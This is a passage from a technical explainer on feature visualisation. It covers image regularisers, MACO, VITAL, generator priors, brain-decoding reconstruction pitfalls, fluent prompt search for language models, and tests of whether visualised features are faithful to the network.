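| Smooth: 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Flat: 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The alternating row has the highest value when λ is below 0.5, and the smooth row when λ is between 0.5 and about 1.67. Above that, the flat row has the highest value, although it hardly excites the unit. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough to remove the noise without removing everything else.

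A single sharp edge, such as 0, 0, 3, 3, has the same total variation as the smooth row. Some versions of the penalty square the differences, which gives penalties of 3 for the smooth row, 9 for the edge and 27 for the alternating row. Either version gives an alternating pattern the same penalty whether it is noise or the stripes of a real object.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski ran into this problem when they compared different strengths of the penalty. They searched for latents rather than pixels because Stable Diffusion works on latents, which are compressed versions of images that largely preserve their layout. For the channels of one layer, a weak penalty usually gave the clearest pictures, and stronger ones smoothed them too much. But one channel responded to fine, feather-like textures, and any penalty erased them. For most of the features they visualised from a sparse autoencoder trained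 on the same layer, even the weakest penalty began to remove the structure, so a setting that suits one kind of unit may not suit another.

Blurring the image during the search has a similar effect to penalising roughness. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and blurring weakens the high-frequency waves most. Suppose each step adds 1 to the strength of a low-frequency wave and a high-frequency wave, and the blur then keeps 99 per cent of the first and 50 per cent of the second. Over many steps, their strengths approach 99 and 1 respectively. *Feature Visualization* points out that this is equivalent to penalising the squared strength of each wave, with a larger penalty for higher frequencies. Blurring also weakens sharp edges, which a bilateral filter partly avoids by smoothing the image while preserving its edges.

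Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring with three other constraints. One shrinks all pixel values slightly at each step, and the other two set pixels to zero if they are faint or contribute little to the activation. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and selected four by eye. For the class "gorilla", some combinations produced fine detail, some broad shapes, and others only sparse outlines of the important regions. The network and the class were the same each time, so these differences came from the constraints. Choosing settings by eye also favours pictures that match what people expect a gorilla to look like.

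### Moving the image during the search

Another approach favours patterns that still excite the unit after a small movement. At each step, the search shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before calculating the gradient. The objective becomes

average of a(τ(x))

where τ is a random transformation. Small random shifts are called jitter, which *Feature Visualization* traces to *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a Google blog post.

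Suppose a unit multiplies four pixels by −1, 1, −1 and 1 and adds up the results. The row 0, 3, 0, 3 gives it an activation of 6, but moving the pattern by one pixel changes the row to 3, 0, 3, 0 and the activation to −6. A second unit has the weights −1, −1, 1 and 1, and the edge 0, 0, 3, 3 also gives it an activation of 6. Moving this edge by one pixel in either direction reduces the activation only to 3. Jitter therefore discourages patterns that have to line up exactly with the pixels, but it allows sharp edges.

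Jitter also reduces checkerboard patterns because it changes which pixels receive the larger gradients. Odena and colleagues show this with DeepDream, a method that strengthens whatever a layer already detects in an image. Keeping the image in one position produced severe artefacts, and moving it at each step reduced them.

The movements must not be too large. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski used no transformations in Stable Diffusion, they found dense, repeating patterns. For channels, the weakest setting they tried usually worked best. It combined a jitter of one position in the latent, rotation of up to 5 degrees and scaling by a factor of up to 1.1. The strongest setting, with rotation of up to 45 degrees, often removed recognisable structure.

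The transformations can also change what the picture seems to show. For one sparse autoencoder feature, weak constraints produced a muddy texture that looked like a crowd, while stronger transformations or a penalty on extreme latent values produced cables. Cables also appear in the dataset images that excite this feature, so the constraints probably helped the search find a more meaningful pattern. But since the same feature produced both the crowd and the cables, a picture can be misleading about its target even when it contains little noise.

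### Changing the direction of steepest ascent

Preconditioning changes how the search moves through the space of images. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, the search adjusts the waves that make up the image:

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

Here z contains the adjustable numbers for each wave, w is a fixed scale for each frequency, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves to form an image. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and this correlation is roughly the same across the image. The Fourier transform removes such correlations, and a suitable w gives every frequency equal energy in z. *Feature Visualization* also removes correlations between colours, as measured in the training images.

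w determines how quickly each wave can grow. If g is the gradient for a wave in the image, the gradient for the corresponding entry of z is wg. A step of gradient ascent with step size η changes this entry by ηwg, which changes the wave in the image by ηw²g. If w is 1 for a slow wave and 0.1 for a fast one, each step changes the slow wave 100 times as much for the same g. With Adam, an optimiser that evens out the sizes of the steps in z, the difference is closer to a factor of ten.

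Preconditioning leaves the objective unchanged, so its effect as a regulariser depends partly on when the search stops. If each wave has one best strength, independent of the others, the slow and fast waves behave like the shared and opposed errors in the earlier example with two training inputs. The slow wave gets close to its best strength within 50 steps, while the fast one takes thousands. Preconditioning then favours smooth images only if the search stops early.

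The activation of a real unit has many local maxima, and preconditioning can change which of them the search reaches. Once the search has settled at a different maximum, running it longer does not undo the change. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), a paper on visualisations that start from photographs, likewise says the Fourier form leads the search to more natural-looking images.

*Feature Visualization* reports mixed evidence on whether preconditioning does more than speed up optimisation. Ordinary gradient ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so preconditioning may only reach the same result faster. But preconditioning still seems to reduce high-frequency patterns when all other constraints are switched off.

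Szokalski and Modrzejewski tested a closely related method, which weakens the high frequencies in the gradient at each step. It improved or matched the result in nearly every comparison. But running the search for 1,000 or 2,000 steps produced visible high-frequency artefacts, even at learning rates that gave good pictures after 100 steps. This suggests that such methods delay fine patterns rather than prevent them.

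### The 2017 recipe

*Feature Visualization* combines preconditioning with random transformations. Most of its pictures come from a version of GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. The search takes 2,560 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05, using waves and colours from which it has removed correlations. At each step, it transforms the image as follows:

1. Add a border of 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
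2. Shift the image by up to 16 pixels.
3. Rescale it by a factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Cut off the border.

A single run produces one picture, which may show just part of what excites the unit. The article therefore also optimises several images together, with a term in the objective that rewards differences between them. One unit's ordinary visualisation looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Some of the more varied pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur. Photographs that excited the unit supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture to fur. But rewarding differences can introduce unrelated details, such as extra eyes.

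### Why the recipe fails on deeper networks

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the recipe fails on large modern classifiers, no matter how many transformations it includes. To study the problem, they applied it to a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines them using attention. They made ten visualisations for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, measured the strength of every image frequency and averaged the results. The visualisations had much more energy at high frequencies than the ImageNet training photographs did. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

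They suggest that the fixed scale w no longer holds back high frequencies in very deep networks. Preconditioning slows the growth of fine patterns without preventing it, so a strong enough gradient towards high frequencies can still fill the image with them. But vision transformers differ from VGG in many ways besides depth, and the measurement does not separate the effect of depth from the effects of the other differences.

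Zhu and Cangelosi used Fourier optimisation with jitter, scaling and rotation to generate pictures from four networks, ranging from MobileNet, with about 4.2 million weights, to the vision transformer ViT-B/16, with about 86 million. After 1,000 steps, the pictures from all four showed recognisable features, with red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly". The transformer's pictures were more diffuse and lacked clear outlines, which Zhu and Cangelosi attributed to its use of attention across the whole image. They judged the pictures by eye.

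### Fixing the magnitude

Fel and colleagues replace the fixed scale with a strict constraint, in a method they call MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation). Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks lie. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over natural images, such as those in ImageNet, and changes only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

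where r contains the fixed magnitudes and φ the adjustable phases. This halves the number of values to optimise and removes the need to choose λ. Fel and colleagues justify the constraint with experiments on human vision, which found that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

Any four-pixel row is the sum of its average, a medium wave that completes one cycle over the four pixels, and a fine wave that alternates from one pixel to the next. For the smooth row 0, 1, 2, 3, the average is 1.5, the medium wave's magnitude is 1.41 and the fine wave's is 0.5. With these values fixed by the constraint, the search can slide the medium wave along the row and flip the fine one, which gives rows such as 3, 2, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 3, 2. It cannot produce the alternating row, which needs a fine wave of magnitude 1.5 and no medium wave.

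The constraint also excludes the flat row, which has no waves, and the sharp edge 0, 0, 3, 3, which has no fine wave and a stronger medium one. In full-sized images, it excludes unusually smooth pictures as well as those with too much fine detail. Few real photographs have exactly the average magnitudes, so it excludes most of them too. If a unit mainly detects a fine texture, MACO cannot fill the image with that texture at full strength. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing what a network has learned, including its spurious features, may require images with unnatural frequencies.

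MACO still needs random transformations, but only two kinds. It adds noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel and enlarges random crops that cover a quarter of the image on average. The search takes 256 steps. MACO can also average the pixel gradients from all the steps to find the regions that mattered most, then make the rest of the image transparent.

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 recipe, using 500 visualisations per method for each network. In the table, "distance from photographs" measures how far a visualisation's internal activations are from those of real images of the same class, so lower is better. The last two columns give the range of accuracies with which six other classifiers recognised the intended class.

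| Network | Distance from photographs, 2017 recipe | Distance from photographs, MACO | Recognised by other networks, 2017 recipe | Recognised by other networks, MACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,815 | 1,473 | 25–61% | 64–96% |
| ViT | 1,817 | 1,097 | 25–62% | 48–84% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,837 | 1,248 | 20–64% | 82–97% |

The fixed magnitude does not explain all of this improvement. In a separate test on FlexiViT, removing the transparency, the crops and the noise raised MACO's distance from 572 to 707. That was worse than the full 2017 recipe, at 673, and only slightly better than the recipe without its transformations, at 736. It also raised the class score from 5.1 to 11.7, so the images that excited the network most were not the most realistic.

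Fel and colleagues tested whether the pictures helped 174 people predict a network's behaviour. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and had to choose the copy that would excite a given unit more. They did better with MACO's pictures than with those from the 2017 method, which gave no significant advantage over having no pictures.

### Repetition and conflicting results

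A later comparison was less favourable to MACO. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tested whether each network would assign its own visualisations to the intended class. They also tested CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. CLIP correctly classified 65 to 71 per cent of the real photographs.

| Network | Own classification, 2017 recipe | Own classification, MACO | CLIP, 2017 recipe | CLIP, MACO |
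|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3% | 29.4% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1% | 66.1% | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5% | 9.2% | 4.9% | 9.3% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3% | 44.3% | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0% | 24.9% | 10.3% | 17.5% |

A network often misclassifies an image made to raise one of its class scores, because maximising one score does not keep the others low, and the image may contain patterns that raise another class's score even more. Görgün and colleagues also found that both methods often repeated the same motif across the picture. Fixing the magnitude limits exactly regular repetition, because such repetition concentrates energy in a few frequencies, but it does not prevent irregular copies of an eye or a wing. Their method, which matches the activations of real photographs, did much better on nearly all these measures.

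These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, in which other networks recognised at least 82 per cent of MACO's pictures for ResNetV2. The studies used different versions of ResNet, and the images were 512 pixels across in the earlier study and 224 in the later one. In both, the researchers were comparing their own new method with existing ones. MACO usually improved on the 2017 recipe in both studies, but the size of the improvement seems to depend heavily on the settings.

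### Starting from a photograph

A search can also start from a photograph and change it to excite a unit more strongly. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) does this with Fourier optimisation and a version of MACO's crops and noise. It also penalises differences between the new image's activations and the photograph's at one layer of the network, with a weight λ. When λ is small, new patterns appear all over the picture, and when it is large, the picture hardly changes. Measuring the difference in pixels instead produces faint patterns across the whole image, while using an early layer concentrates the changes on details that matter to the unit.

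A more natural starting point can still lead to a wrong interpretation. When the method started from a photograph of an iguana, it could add features of a school bus, even though the original photograph had strongly lowered the network's score for that class. The resulting picture shows what would raise the score, not what the network had detected in the iguana. The paper therefore recommends combining the pictures with a map of the regions in the original photograph that influenced the unit.

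Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, also start from photographs, but they add no image penalty and instead change how the network passes the gradient back. Normally, a ReLU neuron passes back the full signal if its input is just above zero and nothing if it is just below. Their method makes this switch gradual, so a neuron just below zero passes back almost half. In max pooling, it shares the gradient among the inputs instead of sending it all to the largest. These changes affect the direction of the search but not the network's outputs.

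After ten steps towards the class "ostrich", recognisable necks, eyes and beaks appeared in photographs that had contained no ostriches. Ordinary gradient ascent usually produced noise under the same conditions. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the changes also predicted the network's responses better than those from ordinary gradient ascent, with an error 5.5 times lower for ResNet50, 3.3 times lower for VGG and 2.8 times lower for a vision transformer.

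The patterns the method produced for different classes were more alike than those from ordinary gradient ascent. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that this is because the classes share visual features, but some of the pattern may instead have little to do with the chosen class. They tested only class scores and left hidden neurons to future work.

### Searching inside an image generator

Szokalski and Modrzejewski needed a recognisable starting point to visualise later layers of Stable Diffusion. In their test, every search that started from random noise also ended in noise, both for ordinary channels and for sparse autoencoder features. They therefore strengthened the chosen feature while the model generated an image, and started the search from that image. The search took only 100 steps and combined filtered gradients, small transformations and a penalty on latent values outside the model's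 usual range.

With these constraints, many of the autoencoder features gave clear pictures, including roses, human figures and the foam of waterfalls. One feature consistently produced diagonal strokes. The dataset images that excited it shared a diagonal composition but no object or texture, and the composition was easy to overlook without the visualisation. Most ordinary channels gave unclear pictures, perhaps because each responds to several unrelated things. The researchers chose their settings by examining 30 channels and 30 features from one layer, and judged the results by eye.

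Even the successful searches produced higher activations than ordinary images do. The diagonal feature reached 10.6, although its highest activation on ordinary images was between 3 and 4. A channel whose pictures mixed eyes, paws and feathers reached 14.3, compared with a normal range of 3 to 5. A very high activation therefore does not distinguish a clear visualisation from a confusing one.

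## When the realism comes from a learned prior

Smoothness penalties and MACO's fixed magnitudes use only simple statistics of photographs. A model trained on real images is a much stronger prior because it also captures which shapes, textures and objects occur together. Searches with such a prior produce realistic pictures, but the realism can hide how little of a picture comes from the network under study. The same problem affects reconstructions of what people see from their brain activity, and even real examples can mislead researchers about what a unit detects.

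### Searching through a generator

An image generator is a network G that turns a list of numbers z, called the latent code, into a picture. The search can adjust this code instead of the pixels:

maximise a(G(z)) − λ‖z‖²

As before, a is the unit's activation. The gradient passes from the unit back to the pixels and then through the generator to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. The penalty keeps the code close to values typical for the generator. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used generators as priors to make pictures for the output neurons of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. They described the results as highly interpretable.

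Another method adjusts the pixels directly but adds a second gradient:

new x = x + η (∂a(x)/∂x + λ ∂log p(x)/∂x)

Here p(x) is a model's estimate of how probable the image x is among real images. Following the first gradient increases the activation, and following the second makes the image more plausible. Diffusion models suit this method because learning to remove noise from images gives them an estimate of the second gradient.

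Both methods mix what the unit detects with what is likely under the prior. Suppose a unit responds to fur and ignores eyes. An unconstrained search would add only fur, but a generator trained on photographs of dogs' faces may be able to add fur only together with eyes. The search then produces a face with eyes, and the picture doesn't show that the unit ignores them. If another unit responded most to fur without eyes, the generator could not produce that input. Görgün and colleagues consider this ambiguity a key drawback of generator priors.

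### How weak evidence returns the prior

Bayes' rule shows how a prior can take over. It multiplies the prior probability of each possible answer by the probability of the evidence if that answer were true. Suppose some property of images, such as the brightness of an object, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across real images. A measurement of one image gives 5, but the measurement noise has a variance of 9. If both distributions are bell curves, the most probable value x maximises

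−x²/2 − (5 − x)²/(2 × 9)

The slope of this expression is zero when x = (5 − x)/9, so x = 0.5. In general, the estimate is the measurement divided by one plus the noise variance. This is the same shrinkage as in ridge regression, with the noise variance as the penalty.

| Noise variance | Estimate if the measurement is 5 | Estimate if it is −5 | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.55 | −4.55 | 0.09 |
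| 1 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.99 |

With very noisy measurements, opposite results lead to almost the same answer, which is close to the prior mean.

Many generators draw a random plausible answer instead of returning the most probable one. At a noise variance of 9, the most probable answers have a variance of only 0.1 across images. Random drawing adds the remaining 0.9, which gives the outputs a variance of 1, the same as real images. This total is the same at every noise level, so we can't tell from the realism or variety of the pictures how much the measurement contributed.

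Feature visualisation with a learned prior uses the same calculation, with the activation in place of the evidence. When λ is large, or when the unit responds weakly to everything the prior allows, the search returns a typical image.

### Matching the activations of real images

VITAL, Görgün and colleagues' method, uses real images without a generator. It looks for a picture whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, rather than one that maximises the unit's activation. For a class, the references are 50 random training photographs of that class. For a hidden neuron, they are the 50 image patches, each from a different photograph, that activate it most.

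For each channel, VITAL sorts the activations of every reference image from lowest to highest and averages the sorted lists. It assigns the lowest average to the position where the generated picture has its lowest activation, the second lowest average to the position with the second lowest activation, and so on. The search then changes the pixels to reduce the squared differences between the picture's activations and these targets.

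Suppose a channel detects eyes at four positions, and the averaged reference list is 0, 0, 1, 5, so a typical photograph has one clear eye. If the generated picture has activations of 5, 1, 4 and 6, the targets are 1, 0, 0 and 5. Moving the activations towards these targets removes the eyes at the first and third positions, whereas a search for maximum activation might strengthen all four. This is how VITAL avoids the repeated motifs of earlier methods. But the targets do not specify where the eye should be, which may be why VITAL still has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

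Reference images for a neuron that detects beaks may also contain grass, which would then appear in the picture. For hidden neurons, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much that activation contributed to the neuron's response.

The table shows how often each network assigned VITAL's pictures to the intended class, and how often CLIP did so for VITAL's pictures and for real photographs.

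| Network | Own classification, VITAL | CLIP, VITAL | CLIP, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 99.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 100.0% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 99.9% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 99.8% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 89.6% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

MACO's highest CLIP score in the same comparison was 17.5 per cent. For ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised VITAL's pictures more often than it recognised photographs, perhaps because averaging over 50 references produces an especially typical example.

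In a study with 58 people, VITAL did better than the other methods on three tasks. Participants rated how well pictures matched a class name, rated how well pictures of hidden neurons matched images that excite those neurons, and described class pictures in their own words. The third task is the most convincing, because participants had no hint about the answer. The median similarity between their descriptions and the correct class was more than 0.2 higher with VITAL than with the other methods. The second task favours VITAL because the method builds its pictures from the same kind of images that participants compared them with. In a separate study with 42 people, participants answered 95.2 per cent of questions about hidden neurons correctly with VITAL and 88.9 per cent with MACO.

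These studies measure whether people can understand the pictures, but the reference images largely determine what the pictures show. When the researchers added 5, 10 and 20 images from outside the class to the references, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6 per cent to 61.0, 56.2 and 47.3 per cent. The same classifier still assigned at least 99.8 per cent of the pictures to the intended class each time. Similarly, one ResNet50 channel responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, and VITAL can produce a picture of either, depending on which group of patches serves as the reference.

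VITAL can still reveal a spurious feature that the references contain. Its pictures for three channels important to the class "pineapple" showed groups of fruit, probably because many training photographs do. But it is unlikely to show a pattern that activates the unit and is missing from the references, such as the faint patterns behind some adversarial examples. For the mushroom class "agaric", using relevance reduced the picture to the cap and its colour, which people may find harder to recognise than a whole mushroom. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between making a picture easy to interpret and representing the model's reasoning accurately.

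### Reconstructing pictures from brain activity

Brain decoding provides a clearer test of learned priors, because researchers know which picture the person saw. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. A typical decoder translates voxel activity into image features, often those of CLIP, and passes them to a generator that produces a picture.

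Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, examined two such decoders, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both use diffusion models and had produced realistic results on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain responses to everyday photographs. The researchers compared them with iCNN, an older method that adjusts a picture until its features in an image classifier match those decoded from the brain.

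They first repeated the work with Deeprecon, a dataset whose test set includes simple geometric shapes and photographs from different categories than the training photographs. The diffusion-based decoders still produced realistic pictures, but these differed greatly from what the person had seen, even when that was a plain shape. The iCNN pictures looked less realistic but resembled the originals on both datasets.

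In another test, the researchers shuffled each voxel's values across the test images, so that the brain data no longer corresponded to any picture. They then followed the selection procedure of the StableDiffusionReconstruction study, which generated five pictures for each test image and kept the one most similar to it. Even with shuffled data, this produced convincing matches. If an unrelated picture has a 20 per cent chance of looking like a good match, at least one of five will do so 67 per cent of the time. The Brain-Diffuser study had not selected pictures in this way.

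Selection works better when there are few possible outputs. The Natural Scenes Dataset contains about 30,000 brain samples per person, but its pictures fell into about 40 clusters, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis. The test pictures came from the same clusters as the training pictures. When the researchers removed a whole cluster from training, the accuracy of identifying that cluster from the translated features was often 0 per cent.

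Linear regression helps to explain this failure. With the usual squared-weight penalty, or none, its prediction for new brain activity is always a weighted sum of the features in the training set:

predicted features = Σ mᵢyᵢ

where yᵢ contains the features of training image i, and mᵢ is a weight that depends on the new brain activity. If every training image has a value of zero for some feature, the prediction for that feature is also zero, whatever the person sees. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In their simulations, more varied training clusters solved the problem, while more examples from the same clusters did not. The number of clusters needed grew only in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, so the training data do not have to cover every possible combination of features.

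A common score hides the problem. Pairwise identification checks whether a reconstruction is more similar to the correct picture than to another test picture. If a decoder always recognises the category but can only guess within it, its expected score with k equally common categories is

0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)

This is 75 per cent for two categories and 98.75 per cent for 40, although the decoder recovers no detail beyond the category.

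The generator was also a problem. When the researchers gave it the true features of a picture instead of features decoded from brain activity, the diffusion-based methods produced the right kind of scene but did not closely reproduce the picture. Even perfect decoding would therefore not have recovered what the person saw. Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the decoders mainly classified brain activity into familiar categories and the generator filled in the rest. Their own analysis used one person from each dataset, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the general size of the effect.

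### Realism as evidence

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026), by two members of the same group, uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much a realistic picture should raise confidence that a decoder works. The strength of the evidence is the probability that a working decoder would produce a realistic picture, divided by the probability that a non-working one would. In the paper's illustration, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, a ratio of 1.06. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that the decoder works should be only 51 per cent confident after seeing a realistic picture.

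A harder test is to pick out the correct picture from 100 candidates. If a working decoder succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a useless one 1 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 90, and a success should make the same person 99 per cent confident that the decoder works. Producing a higher-resolution picture does not help, because processing after the scan cannot add information about what the person in the scanner saw.

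The prior matters even more when people imagine pictures instead of seeing them, because the brain signal is weaker. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, compared published results for five decoders and found that human judges identified the correct picture 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points less often for imagined pictures than for seen ones. They suggest comparing a reconstruction's score with scores from uninformative signals, including signals from other pictures in the same category, to check how much the score depends on the brain signal. This comparison has not yet been validated as a measure.

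### Attempts to fix the decoders

A different group later found the same weakness in more recent decoders. In *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) removed one broad category at a time, such as animals, from the training data of the person they tested. They then used object detectors to measure how often the reconstructions contained the right object. The table shows the averages over four people and twelve categories.

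| Decoder | Category in training | Category removed | Removed, with synthetic brain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 33.0% | 7.3% | 27.3% |
| MindEye2 | 44.3% | 9.6% | 28.8% |
| Brain-IT | 49.5% | 31.2% | 38.6% |

MindEye2 and Brain-IT did worse even though other people's training data still included the category. Removing the same number of other images made almost no difference, so the missing category was the cause. A standard CLIP-based identification score for MindEye2 fell only from 93.0 to 83.5 per cent, which again shows that such scores can stay high when an object is missing.

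The last column shows a partial remedy, though real brain data still worked better. Kim and colleagues trained an encoder, a model that predicts brain activity from an image, on data that included other people's responses to the removed category but none from the person they tested. They used it to predict that person's responses to pictures of the category, then added these pairs to the decoder's training data. The encoder starts from a vision model that already represents the missing objects, so it only has to learn how such representations relate to voxels. A decoder's pretrained knowledge is in its generator, and without examples it cannot learn which brain activity should make the generator produce those objects. Other people's data also helped the encoder. In a separate test with MindEye2, synthetic data from an encoder trained without anyone's responses to the category recovered 41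 per cent of the lost performance, compared with 59 per cent from one trained on other people's responses. On one person's data, adding the same number of synthetic pairs without the category recovered only 2 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for correctly paired ones that included it.

Kamitani Lab's *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (2026) proposes a different inductive bias, sparsity. If each image feature depends on only a few brain features, a sparse model can learn these relations separately and combine them in new ways, even from a small dataset.

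Test images can also resemble training data in ways unrelated to their content. *NSD-Imagery* (2025) points out that the usual test images for the Natural Scenes Dataset were shown in the same scanning sessions as the training images. Decoders generally scored lower on images shown in a separate session, possibly because brain signals or measurements drift over time.

### Searching for fluent text

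A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, so a search cannot change its input gradually as it can with pixels. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, instead replace one token at a time, using gradients to choose promising candidates. Without a constraint, the prompts that most excite an internal feature are gibberish. The search therefore maximises

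f(t) − λC(t)

where f(t) is the feature's activation on prompt t, and C(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, the average of −log p for each token, given the tokens before it. A low value means that a language model finds the text predictable. Since no single λ suits every feature, the method keeps eight prompts, each for a different λ, and shows how activation changes as the text becomes less fluent.

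The researchers studied Pythia-12B, an open language model, with prompts of 12 tokens. Real text of this length had an average cross-entropy of 3.7, and they treated anything below 6 as reasonably natural. One neuron responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple", and even more strongly to unusual combinations of such phrases. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the search found activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than those of the strongest examples in 500 million tokens of ordinary text.

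Fluent prompts can still give a misleading picture of a neuron. The prompts that pushed this neuron's activation above 5 were mostly phrases about examples, but many unrelated prompts activated it more weakly. The search also depended on its starting point, and the highest activation it found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs. A neuron in an earlier layer responded to list numbers, technical words and "depending", which have no clear common meaning.

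The choice of prior also affects these results. Pythia-12B judged the fluency of its own prompts in these experiments, but Thompson and colleagues report that larger models produce prompts that people understand better. The feature under study is the same, so the improvement comes from the model that judges fluency. When they looked for prompts matching random directions in the model's activations and kept only natural text, searching a large dataset gave slightly stronger responses than optimisation.

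### When real examples mislead

The strongest constraint is to consider only real examples and select those that activate a unit most. This rules out artefacts of optimisation, but it makes the dataset the prior, so anything missing from the dataset has zero probability.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this method on BERT's final layer. In Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets or bags. Each dataset alone suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings had nothing obvious in common.

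The researchers then examined the ten highest-scoring sentences for 25 neurons and for 33 random directions, which combine all the neurons with random weights. Two annotators looked for shared patterns without knowing whether they were seeing these sentences or a random selection. Both found a pattern for 80 per cent of neurons and 82 per cent of random directions, but for only 14 per cent of the random selections. Across four datasets, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

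Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and each dataset occupies a different region. Moving far enough in almost any direction within one dataset therefore leads to a group of similar sentences, and the same direction in another dataset leads to a different group. This explains why random directions seem as meaningful as neurons.

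Some directions have a more general meaning, because certain words become steadily more or less common along them in more than one dataset. A researcher who examines only one dataset cannot distinguish these from directions that are meaningful only within it, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several.

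## Tests of whether a found feature belongs to the network

A pattern that a search finds may come from the network or from the constraints and data that guided the search, and looking at the pattern rarely shows which. Researchers have tested whether a network processes visualisations as it processes photographs, whether visualisations help people predict its responses, and whether a method finds equally convincing features in a network with random weights. Popular methods have done poorly on several of these tests. Since October 2026, researchers have also debated whether finding features in language models requires special methods or whether their neurons are already readable.

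### Comparing visualisations with photographs

If a visualisation of the class "cat" shows what a network detects in cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024) on an unmodified Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), using the 2017 recipe. They visualised the class units in the last layer because it is known what each of these should respond to, such as cats for the "cat" unit.

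For each layer, they compared the activations that two images produce, using rank correlation. This is high when the units that respond most to one image also respond most to the other. They then rescaled the results, which amounts to

similarity = (v − d) / (s − d)

where v is the average correlation between a visualisation and photographs of its class, s is the average between photographs of the same class, and d is the average between photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means that the visualisation resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another. A value of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. If s were 0.5, d were 0.3 and v were 0.32, for example, the similarity would be 0.1.

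The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a useful visualisation should resemble photographs in the middle and later layers, where units respond to parts of objects and more complex patterns. A difference in the earliest layers would matter little, since a visualisation can have unusual colours and edges but still show a cat.

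Even the rise near the end of the network is weak evidence that it processes the two kinds of image alike. The search raises the score of a unit in the last layer, so the layers just before it may respond similarly to both kinds even if earlier layers respond differently.

Passing the test would not prove that a visualisation is faithful either. Geirhos and colleagues compare the test to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but cannot show that a patient is healthy. The test would also be much less informative about a method that optimised for it. VITAL, for example, matches the activations of real photographs, so it would probably score well even where the reference photographs, rather than the unit, determine what the picture shows.

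Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualisations almost at will while its behaviour on natural images stays essentially the same. They therefore advise against relying on visualisations to audit a network that someone else has trained.

### What a maximum leaves open

A better search would not remove the whole problem, because even a perfect one finds only the input that excites a unit most. Suppose that a unit's activation depends on two properties of a picture, each between 0 and 1. One, x₁, is how cat-like the outline is, and the other, x₂, is how cat-like the fur is. Compare two possible units:

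0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

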